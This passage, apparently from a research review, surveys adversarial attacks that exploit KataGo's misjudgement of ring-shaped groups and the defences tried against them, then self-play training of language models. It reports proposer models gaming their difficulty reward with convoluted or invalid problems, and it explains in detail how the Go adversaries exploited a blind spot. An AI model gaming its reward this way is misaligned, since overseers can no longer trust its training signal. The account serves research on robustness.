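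David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same liberties several times and judge the group safe. This is a hypothesis, but the ring clearly matters. When Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently, although the best moves and the status of every group stayed the same.

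Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes Pelrine as a strong amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest available on KGS. Pelrine even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

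Other Go programs have the same weakness. The adversary won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. These rates are low, but even top professionals almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network rather than theirs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, and other people have used the same attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

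### Why self-play missed it

In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so both have the same blind spot. If one side forms a ring, the other also rates it as safe and is unlikely to attack it. The ring then usually survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the mistaken evaluation. Rings are also rare in normal play, so the network gets few chances to learn about them.

This resembles the "mediocre stable state" that Ficici and Pollack described, except that KataGo kept improving at the rest of the game. Further self-play did not remove the flaw. A larger network from December 2022, which had trained for longer, lost all 50 test games to the adversary at 200 simulations per move.

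KataGo still had more to learn about Go after training on nearly three billion positions. An opponent trained on a million games found a weakness that self-play had missed, and KataGo learned to defend against that opponent after its developers added suitable positions to its training.

### Why more search was not enough

Search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so when the ring's capture is too far ahead for the search to reach, it mostly averages evaluations with the same error. If the capture is close enough, the search reaches a position where the stones are gone and lowers its estimate.

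Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had learned to set deeper traps. In games against KataGo at low search, an early version captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. For the final version, playing against KataGo at 10 million simulations, the average was 8.4 moves. If a search considered five moves per turn, looking two moves further ahead would mean examining 25 times as many continuations.

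The researchers also chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move. Even with a billion simulations, it chose a losing move in all five.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions that Wu had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 400 games against a new network that used search. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training. It won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings. But it partly forgot its earlier attack, and its win rate against the old network fell from 97% to 56%.

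Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. They ran repeated rounds of attack and defence, and they built a Go program with a different type of network. For each defence, they trained new adversaries:

| Defence | New attack | Wins at 512 simulations | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's |
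|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 | ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 | ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, by the last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, by a separate adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
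| Vision transformer | ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The last column matters because an attacker could get a 50% win rate by repeating the defender's own training, using 100% of the defender's compute. Most of these attackers won more often with much less compute. The attack on the transformer is an exception because the transformer had trained only briefly and the attacker's total includes the original adversary's training. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less compute than the transformer's own training.

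The "gift" attack exploits a different flaw. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo resists this attack better when it searches more.

In the repeated rounds, KataGo trained until it reliably beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Later versions of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and later adversaries beat the earlier versions of KataGo. Both sides therefore improved against past opponents rather than cycling, but KataGo did not become robust against new ones. A separate adversary that had never met the intermediate versions still won 81% of games at 512 simulations, though only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo in ordinary play, where the final version lost 66% of its games against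 the network it had started from.

Wu had suggested that convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, might be the cause of the vulnerability, so Tseng and colleagues tried a transformer. They trained it only on its own games, and it reached roughly top human strength with 32,768 simulations per move. The original adversary had never trained against the transformer but still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 simulations, so convolution is not the only cause.

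Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the vulnerability, because all the vulnerable programs appear to have been trained that way. But they did not compare these programs with an equally strong one trained in another way. The research organisation FAR.AI also mentions the strategic structure of Go as a possible explanation in its summary of the work, *Beyond the Board*.

The defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on but poorly against variations. Rings can differ in size, location and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to people, but Tseng and colleagues found that what the network learned about one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to others. In the repeated rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Competition between an attacker and a defender can therefore keep exposing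 weaknesses for a long time without producing a robust player.

Tseng and colleagues suggest developing attacks that take less compute, so that KataGo can train against more of them. They also suggest population methods such as PSRO, or DeepNash's approach to finding equilibria, but tested neither.

### Robustness in 2026

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and one of the newer ring attacks to its training. The May 2024 results in the table show that this change had not solved the problem. By then, a few tenths of a percent of self-play games were starting from selected positions.

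KataGo's self-play has since switched to transformers, but it is unclear how robust the new networks are. Tseng and colleagues tested no official KataGo network later than May 2024, and KataGo's published training updates do not report tests against newly trained adversaries. The earlier transformer result suggests that the new design alone may not remove the flaw, although that transformer had far less training. Tseng and colleagues also cite *ResTNet* (2024), which found that a network combining convolution and transformer layers was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

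### Dedicated attacks and ordinary play

One reply is that the programs lose this way only when an opponent sets out to exploit them. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Someone trying to play good Go is unlikely to build the kind of ring that the attack requires.

A match in July 2026 supports this reply. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), he needed the handicap because humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

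Shin lost the first game and won the second by playing cautiously to protect the early lead. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that he won the last game by 11.5 points. Shin, the world's best player, needed a head start to win with ordinary play, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it nine stones.

Finding the flaw took a dedicated attacker and a lot of computation, but it only had to be found once. Afterwards, Pelrine could exploit it by hand, even against programs whose networks the adversary had never trained against. A program's results in ordinary play are therefore weak evidence of how it will do against opponents who know its flaws.

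## Language models that set their own problems

In Go, the opponent makes the game difficult and the rules determine who wins. A language model working on a mathematics question has no natural opponent, and the question doesn't include a way to check the answer. Researchers therefore replace the two players with a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which tries to answer them, and use a verifier to check the answers. Often the same network acts as both proposer and solver, with different instructions for each role.

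*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that existing theory mostly covers zero-sum games such as Go, whereas a model that states conjectures and a model that proves them cooperate in different roles. The convergence guarantees for fictitious play and double oracle do not carry over here. Because there is no evenly matched opponent, the difficulty of the tasks depends on how researchers reward the proposer.

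### SPIN

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, an early form of self-play for language models. People supply both the questions and the reference answers, so the model does not propose problems. It learns to tell the reference answers from those its previous version wrote, which makes its own answers more like the references. The new version then writes the next round of answers.

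With a 7-billion-parameter model, SPIN's first round about matched DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and was given 62,000 new examples. The second round beat DPO on most of the benchmarks. SPIN's design limits how far the model can improve, because the opponent gets better each round but the reference answers people chose stay fixed. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from those, it has nothing left to learn.

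### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human-written questions as well. Their model writes small programming tasks, each built from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Suppose the program squares a number and adds 1, the input is 3 and the output is 10. Hiding a different part gives a different type of task:

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it has to find | How Python checks the answer |
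|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the program and the input 3 | the output | it must equal 10 |
| Abduction | the program and the output 10 | an input | the program must turn it into 10, so −3 is also right |
| Induction | some input–output pairs and a short description | a program | it must also give the right outputs for hidden pairs |

The proposer does not need to supply the answer to its own task, because Python runs the program and records the output. Python also rejects programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. Training began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. The proposer is given some of its earlier tasks and instructed to write something different.

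If the solver's solve rate on a task is s, the proposer's reward is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

Tasks that the solver always or never gets right therefore earn nothing, while a task with a solve rate of 0.25 earns 0.75 and one with a solve rate of 0.75 earns 0.25. The variance of the solver's reward is the same at both solve rates, but this rule gives three times as much reward for the harder task.

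The solver makes only a few attempts at each task, so a very hard task often looks impossible and brings the proposer no reward. If the solver makes eight attempts and succeeds with probability p each time, the proposer's expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. The rule therefore favours tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With unlimited attempts, the best task would be one that the solver almost never solves.

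Zhao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and compared them with models of the same size that other teams had trained on human-written problems. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores:

| Model | Starting model | Human-written problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | – | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
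| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| CodeR1 | Instruct | 12,000 (coding) | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base | 57,000 (mathematics) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | Coder | 484,000 (both) | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The best Absolute Zero model led overall by 1.8 points and in coding by 0.3, but models trained on human-written mathematics problems were better at mathematics. Results also depended on the starting model. Among models that started from the plain base version, Open-Reasoner-Zero beat Absolute Zero by 1.8 points. Absolute Zero added 3.2 points to the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, while training on human-written mathematics problems added 4.5. Self-made tasks could therefore replace human-written ones with little loss in performance, but they were not consistently better.

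The evidence for transfer is stronger. Absolute Zero trained the Coder model only on programming tasks, yet the model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on human-written coding problems. That comparison overstates Absolute Zero's advantage, because most of those models started from the Instruct version, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from the Coder version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2.

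Larger models also gained more. The overall scores of the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Coder models rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model appeared to level off, while the other two kept improving beyond 200 steps. Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, and they call for research on safer training.

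### Majority vote in place of a verifier

Python can check programs, but most questions have no such verifier. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the solver's own majority answer instead. They start a Challenger (the proposer) and a Solver from the same base model and train them in turn. The Solver answers each new mathematics question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match this label, the Challenger earns

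1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Suppose six of the ten answers are 12. The Challenger earns 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the Solver then trains on 12 as the correct answer, even if the true answer is 15. As a partial safeguard, the Solver trains only on questions where three to seven answers agree, since very low agreement often means that the question is ambiguous.

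The gains in Huang and colleagues' abstract differ from those in their tables. In the main tables, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks and from 26.3 to 31.2 on three tests of general reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 48.6 to 53.7 and from 32.0 to 34.5. With an untrained Challenger, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 45.0 in mathematics, so training the Challenger to find suitable questions accounted for most of that model's mathematics gain.

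Training the 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled problems produced higher scores than R-Zero on six of ten benchmarks and lower scores on the other four. Training with R-Zero first and then on the labelled problems raised scores by up to 2.35 points over training on the labelled problems alone.

The method's weakness is that its labels become less accurate as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues found that 79% of the labels matched GPT-4o's answers in the first round, but only 63% did in the third. The models' scores later fell as well.

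### Tasks drawn from documents

A closed loop also limits what a model can learn. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a person with only a Python interpreter to learn from could master Python, but not the much larger body of knowledge in real software. They make the same criticism of R-Zero and of Language Self-Play, a method that used no outside data to improve a model's ability to follow instructions.

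*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) brings in outside knowledge from 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. This gives the proposer an advantage over the solver even though both are the same network, and it allows questions on subjects where no program can check the answers. The proposer's answers can still be wrong, because the model may extract them incorrectly.

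In one example, the passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later it generated a question about the distance from another planet to its star, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the star during an eclipse. To answer it, the solver had to set the ratio of size to distance equal for the moon and the star.

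Liu and colleagues reran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same base models and averaged the scores over 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. In another comparison, a fixed model with 32 billion parameters wrote the questions:

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32-billion proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
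| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE beat the much larger fixed proposer every time, which supports using a proposer that adapts. The ranking of the other methods is less certain. Absolute Zero did better than R-Zero on three of the four models in this comparison, whereas Huang and colleagues had found R-Zero ahead in mathematics on all four. Each team's own method won in its own tests, so small differences between these systems are weak evidence that one is better.

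Liu and colleagues also tested each role against an early version of the other. The early solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35% on questions from later proposers, and later solvers raised the pass rate on the early proposer's questions from 55% to 85%. Both roles therefore improved on their earlier versions, which would not have been visible from a solve rate that stays near one half. Without the documents, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.7 instead of 43.9.

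### Zero-sum games as training for reasoning

Another approach gives the language model an opponent. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One network plays both sides, reasons in text before each move, and receives a reward only when the game ends. The rules decide who wins, so training needs no proposer or answer key.

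One side may have a better chance of winning, so SPIRAL keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the result. Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win, normally worth 1, then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning before they moved, and their scores on general reasoning fell.

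Liu and colleagues compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 games played by a 32-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
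| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

On the mathematics benchmarks alone, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 32.4 to 42.9, although it had not trained on any mathematics problems. The hide-and-seek agents had shown much weaker transfer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned habits of reasoning that are useful in both games and mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to label the models' reasoning, and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions.

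Some of the gain may come from bringing out abilities the models already had. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 43.4, though a three-card game cannot have taught it much mathematics. The Llama and DeepSeek models, the two that had already received further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that moved at random made performance collapse. Training against the language models Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the final gains were smaller than with self-play.

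| Training step | Wins against fixed Gemini | Wins against its own version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting a fixed strategy. The win rates alone cannot prove this, because a model that was really improving would also win more often, and a self-play model that had stopped improving would still win about half its games. The benchmark scores are better evidence, and they suggest that a model learns more that is useful on other tasks by playing an opponent that keeps changing than by playing a fixed one.

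### Theorem proving

Proof checkers are among the strongest verifiers available. They check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so a model cannot earn a reward with a plausible but invalid proof. The difficulty is finding enough proofs to learn from. In expert iteration, a common method, a model attempts a fixed list of statements and is then trained on the proofs that worked. Dong and Ma (2025) note in *STP* that this soon plateaus because the model finds few proofs of the remaining statements.

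STP adds a conjecturer that writes new statements. The conjecturer trains on its earlier conjectures that the prover could only just prove, so its conjectures get harder as the prover improves. After generating 51.3 billion tokens (word fragments) in training, the system had proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection, compared with the previous best of 13.1% from expert iteration. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model proved 65.0% of the competition-style problems in the miniF2F test set, but only eight of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a harder university competition.

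Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a similar idea to one hard problem at a time. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it generated variations of the contest problems and trained on the proofs it found for them to help it prove the originals. It solved three of the six. When its direct attempts at a problem all failed, AlphaProof could still learn from easier variations, much as POET's walkers learned to cross hard courses by first training on others.

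*Test-Time Scaling with Weak Verifiers via Self-Play* also applies self-play to a single hard problem, but without relying on a verifier. On a selection of programming problems, its method outperformed the alternatives at every verifier strength, and its lead grew as the verifier got weaker.

### Planting and repairing software bugs

Wei and colleagues apply self-play to real software. Their system, Self-play SWE-RL, uses a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. As the proposer, the model explores a program's code, works out how to run its tests, plants a bug and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect it. As the solver, the model receives the test changes in reverse, which show what the repaired program has to do, and tries to fix the code.

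Automatic checks reject bugs that cause too few previously passing tests to fail. They also revert each changed file separately to confirm that it contributes to the bug. When a repair fails, the broken code can become a new task that resembles the layered mistakes programmers make.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than a version that used the same software and settings but learned from human-written problem descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, and the self-play model had not practised with such descriptions.

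In another experiment relevant to whether tasks need to adapt, Wei and colleagues trained a model only to repair valid, solvable bugs collected from earlier self-play runs. It did worse than the self-play model, which kept planting new bugs. This comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh tasks, because the self-play model also learned from planting the bugs. However, a model trained only to plant bugs got worse at repairing them.

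### How much the solve rate helps

These systems reward the proposer in different ways. The table shows the reward for a valid task, leaving out R-Zero's penalty for repetition. R-Zero uses the share of answers that match the majority, which cannot be zero:

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.04 | −0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
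| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.80 |

When Liu and colleagues tried several of these rewards in SPICE, the two that peak at a 50% success rate did best. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 44.9 with SPICE's own reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. It scored 41.4 with a rule that gave the same reward for any task that was neither trivial nor impossible.

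Wei and colleagues found that a proposer rewarded only for planting valid bugs produced almost as good a solver as one whose reward also depended on the solve rate. They suggest that the proposer can learn little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number, and that the bugs change anyway because the same network is learning to repair them. But they tested a reward adapted from Absolute Zero's, which did worst in SPICE, so a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half might have helped more.

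The proposer may also need more specific feedback. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a model to turn practical decisions, such as planning deliveries, into equations that optimisation software can solve. They rewarded the proposer for problems whose variables and constraints depended on one another, and adjusted this target using problems of medium difficulty for the solver. This reward worked better than one based on the solve rate. Their system matched methods that had used 10,000 to 200,000 human-written examples, without using any itself.

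### Use at leading laboratories

Researchers have since extended the approach to other tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes search agents that write and answer their own questions, and reports that they match or beat strong systems trained on curated questions. *LongZero* (2026) lists further extensions to games and agents.

Meta researchers worked on both SPICE and the software experiments, and Tencent researchers worked on R-Zero. These experiments used open models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the gains would be as large in a leading laboratory's main models. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and point out that outsiders can see self-improvement inside these laboratories only through what the laboratories publish. Across the published work, they found the strongest gains where the verifier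 was most reliable, with formal proof checkers ranking highest and a model's assessment of itself lowest.

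## Why self-play in language models stalls, and what prolongs it

Most experiments with language models that set their own problems were short, and longer runs tend to level off or get worse. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6. Researchers have found several causes of such failures, and fixing one can expose another.

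### A proposer that games its reward

A proposer rewarded for difficulty can learn to write problems that are hard only because they are complicated, and solving these may teach the solver nothing useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Lean, where invalid proofs receive no reward, so a plateau could not be caused by rewarding them.

They began with a large collection of mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level, that other researchers had translated into Lean automatically. They removed easy problems and false statements, took a random sample of 5,000, and discarded those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove, which left 3,323. The aim was to solve as many as possible at least once.

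Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

1. The conjecturer (the proposer) reads each unsolved problem and writes a simpler one that should help to solve it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every original and new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved one.
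4. The solver trains on its successful proofs, and the conjecturer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

For a new problem with solve rate s, the conjecturer's reward is

(1 − s) × max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)).

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A problem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions gets a score of 6 from the guide, and with a solve rate of 0.25 the reward is 4.5. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds, if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the round, or if its complexity is 3 or 4, as when it joins several unrelated claims with "or".

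When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the conjecturer drifted towards that kind of problem. More than 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original set, and its conclusions were nearly ten times as long. For one unsolved problem about side lengths, the guided conjecturer wrote a version that fixed the order of the sides, a case that the full proof has to cover, while the unguided one wrote a convoluted list of alternatives. The unguided conjecturer also produced more problems that the solver could prove, but the solver made less progress on the original set. Coevolution researchers had described a similar failure as a "mediocre stable state".

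To estimate where each method would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved after the model had generated C outputs:

R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)^B).

R₀ is the share solved at the start, C₀ and B set the curve's position and steepness, and A is the limit it approaches. They compared four versions of the conjecturer with a baseline that used reinforcement learning on the original problems alone:

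| Conjecturer | Progress on the 3,323 problems |
|---|---|
| trained, with the guide | fitted limit of 67.1% |
| trained, without the guide | fitted limit of 65.5% |
| frozen | better than the baseline, worse than both versions above |
| trained without the guide or the unsolved problems | no better than the baseline |

The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen conjecturer wrote and ran short of useful practice. This supports training the proposer along with the solver. But the last row shows that a proposer can adapt to the solver throughout training and still contribute nothing.

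The guided version's limit was 7% above the baseline's. After 6.3 million outputs, its 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover could solve with four attempts at each. The baseline did not solve 1,346 of the problems in 4 million outputs, and the guided version solved almost 10% of these in 8 million. This comparison favors the guided version, because the subset contains only problems the baseline failed to solve and the baseline had half as many outputs. A second run of the baseline would probably have solved a few of them too.

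The guide's own contribution is less certain, because its advantage of 1.6 percentage points is about as large as the change in the fitted limit when the researchers left out the last 30% of the data. Even with the guide, the curve levels off with about a third of the problems unsolved. Some of these may be false statements that the filters missed, but nobody knows how many. Bailey and colleagues expect that the guide, which they kept frozen, would also have to learn before the method could solve the hardest problems.

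### A solver that stops varying its answers

A proposer also depends on the solver giving varied answers. If the solver gives the same answer on all eight attempts, its solve rate is either 0 or 1, and most of these systems then give the proposer no reward. Researchers measure variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs and low when it concentrates it on a few.

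Bailey and colleagues showed the effect by training the solver with CISPO, a method that compares answers to the same problem, as GRPO does. The solver's entropy collapsed, most solve rates moved to 0 or 1, and the conjecturer stopped learning. The fitted limit was essentially the same as for CISPO with no conjecturer. Entropy stayed stable under their usual rule, which trains only on correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of one half or less, so it does not keep reinforcing proofs that the solver already finds easily.

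Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that entropy also falls in Absolute Zero, but more slowly when the proposer is frozen. In the Lean experiment, however, a frozen proposer left the solver short of new problems.

They then tested whether Absolute Zero had taught the model to solve new problems, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 99% and zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to about 50%. With 200 attempts at each problem, the original model would solve both almost every time, while the trained model would still solve only one.

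The self-play models did better than the original models when given few attempts and worse when given many, although the difference at many attempts was not statistically significant. On these tests, self-play therefore made the models more reliable without clearly extending what they could solve. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play cannot reach solutions that the original model has no probability of producing.

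Changing Absolute Zero's proposer reward to peak at a solve rate of one half lowered accuracy by 2%, whereas a reward with the same peak had improved SPICE. The best target solve rate may depend on the rest of the system.

### Old questions in new words

R-Zero penalises questions worded like others in the same batch. According to *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the proposer can avoid this penalty by returning to questions from earlier rounds, or by changing the story and keeping the method. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits, for instance, can need the same equations as one about cars and wheels. As R-Zero trained, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, while the wording penalty fell.

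Their system, R-Diverse, uses another model to translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names. It then compares the programs, so that questions with the same solution count as similar. The penalty for repeating earlier rounds is

½[m − 0.5]₊ + ½[a − 0.25]₊,

where m is the similarity to the closest earlier question, a is the average similarity to all of them, and [x]₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If m is 0.9 and a is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. That is half of 0.5, the most that a question can earn for its difficulty.

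The mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way rose in each of five rounds, from 42.6 to 52.6. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9. *OpenSIR* (2025) also supports rewarding variety. Removing its diversity reward reduced the number of concepts covered by the generated problems from 5,914 to 3,328 and the average mathematics score from 29.6 to 26.8.

R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero shrank from 3.5 points to 0.7 when another team, Jinyuan Li and colleagues, repeated the comparison. They also tested OCNR, a 2026 method that measures novelty using the solver's internal representations of questions. The best scores over five rounds were 49.1 for R-Zero, 49.6 for OCNR and 49.8 for R-Diverse.

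Too much pressure for novelty can also lower scores. In Jinyuan Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, a frozen copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others from the same batch and rejects it if any of them is the same type. A question passes about 43% of the time if 10% of the batch shares its type, and 6% of the time if 30% does. Comparing each question with 16 others reduced repetition further but lowered scores, possibly because it also rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

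### Agreement on wrong answers

Varied questions do not help if the answers are wrong. R-Zero has no verifier and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that rewards of this kind, based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, strengthen whatever the model already tended to answer. If it answers 12 in 60% of attempts and 15 in 40%, training pushes the share of 12s towards 100%. This helps if 12 is right, but if 15 is right, the model stops finding the correct answer.

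In He and colleagues' experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method that used such rewards. When the fall came depended on how well the model's initial confidence matched the correctness of its answers, and better tuning did not prevent it. Training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, so these rewards can still help a model adapt to a particular test. In a preliminary experiment, the model kept improving when its reward relied on checking answers, which can be easier than finding them.

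In self-play, the proposer can also choose questions that have no right answer. A question with missing or contradictory conditions produces scattered answers, which makes it look suitably difficult. Jinyuan Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model, to judge R-Zero's questions. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's agreement filter, 27.6% were valid. By round ten, the majority answer was correct for 2.1% of the valid questions.

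In a test of whether invalid questions cause harm, a model trained on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, reached a final mathematics score of 46.5. Another copy, trained on the same set with those 507 questions repaired, reached 49.9.

R-Quest trains the solver to recognise invalid questions before self-play begins, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. During self-play, it rejects a question if more than half of the solver's nine responses label it invalid. From round four onwards, at least 94.5% of its proposed questions were valid. Its mathematics score peaked at 51.9 in round ten, by which time R-Zero's had fallen to 34.6. But R-Quest had reached 51.6 by round five, so the later rounds mostly preserved its gains. Without the validity check it collapsed late in training, and without the novelty check it declined slightly.

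### Filtering tasks compared with correcting rewards

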